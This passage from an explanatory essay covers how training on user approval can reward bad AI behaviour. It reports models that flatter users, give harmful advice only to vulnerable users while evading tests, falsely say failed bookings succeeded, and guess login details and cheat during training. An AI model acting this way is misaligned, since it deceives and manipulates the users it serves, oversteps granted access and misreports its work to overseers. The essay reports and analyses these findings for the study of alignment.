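An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

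OpenAI's checks before the release relied partly on the same kind of approval. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users liked it, and the company had no test for flattery that could have delayed the release. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

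The episode is good evidence that approval from users can reward the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it published no test that separated their effects.

### Models that target vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same incentive under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In a therapy-like setting, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when a user wanted to hear this. In a flight-booking setting, it learned to say that a booking had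 succeeded when the booking system had failed, because the user couldn't see the error.

In the therapy experiment, the researchers at first assumed that every user would reward such answers. They then made only 2% of users vulnerable, describing them for example as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. A random sample of its conversations would have contained mostly good advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity also failed to detect the change.

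Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

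All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues had chosen situations where they expected trouble, so the results show what this kind of training can produce, not how often it happens with real users. The same problems also appeared in models from another family with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most of this behaviour needs no long-term plan. Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so limiting optimisation to one step would not have helped. MONA would be more relevant to another of their settings, where the chatbot advised users unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated its later replies more highly. The chatbot therefore gained from changing the person who rated it, much like the robot that hid Hugh's glasses. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic.

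These failures do not refute the 2014 proposal. Arthur predicts a considered judgement, whereas a thumbs-up is a quick reaction from someone who may not know that the booking failed. Training on users' ratings is less like Arthur than like a method that Christiano worried about in the post on Arbital, in which developers search through many possible agents and keep those that score well on some measure of approval. He expected such a search to find agents that pursue the measure itself and may behave differently outside the tests.

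### Approval and outcomes in 2026

The large laboratories combine both kinds of reward. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it first trains a model to imitate good responses, and then uses RL with signals from many sources. These include outcomes, such as whether an answer is correct, and approval, such as whether users like it. They also cover whether the answer is helpful and safe, and whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour. OpenAI considers it difficult to choose and weight these signals, and it was still working on this part of training in 2026. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the company lists changes to how it grades responses during RL among the improvements that made the model better aligned than its predecessor.

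Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a similar mixture. Paid workers choose between responses, and further training aims to make the model's behaviour match the values in a document called Claude's constitution. The model also practises in RL environments for tasks that include programming and operating a computer. The card's description of training doesn't give the relative weight of each kind of feedback.

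Some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and it then did this in environments it hadn't trained in. Anthropic checked all environments of this type and removed the faulty ones from future training runs. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeds in cheating during training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model.

Thumbs-up ratings did not contribute to this failure. If a reward depends only on whether the model gets into an account, the model earns as much for guessing a password as for using one the user provided. An overseer who rated the model's steps could object to the guess, but would have to notice it among all the other steps.
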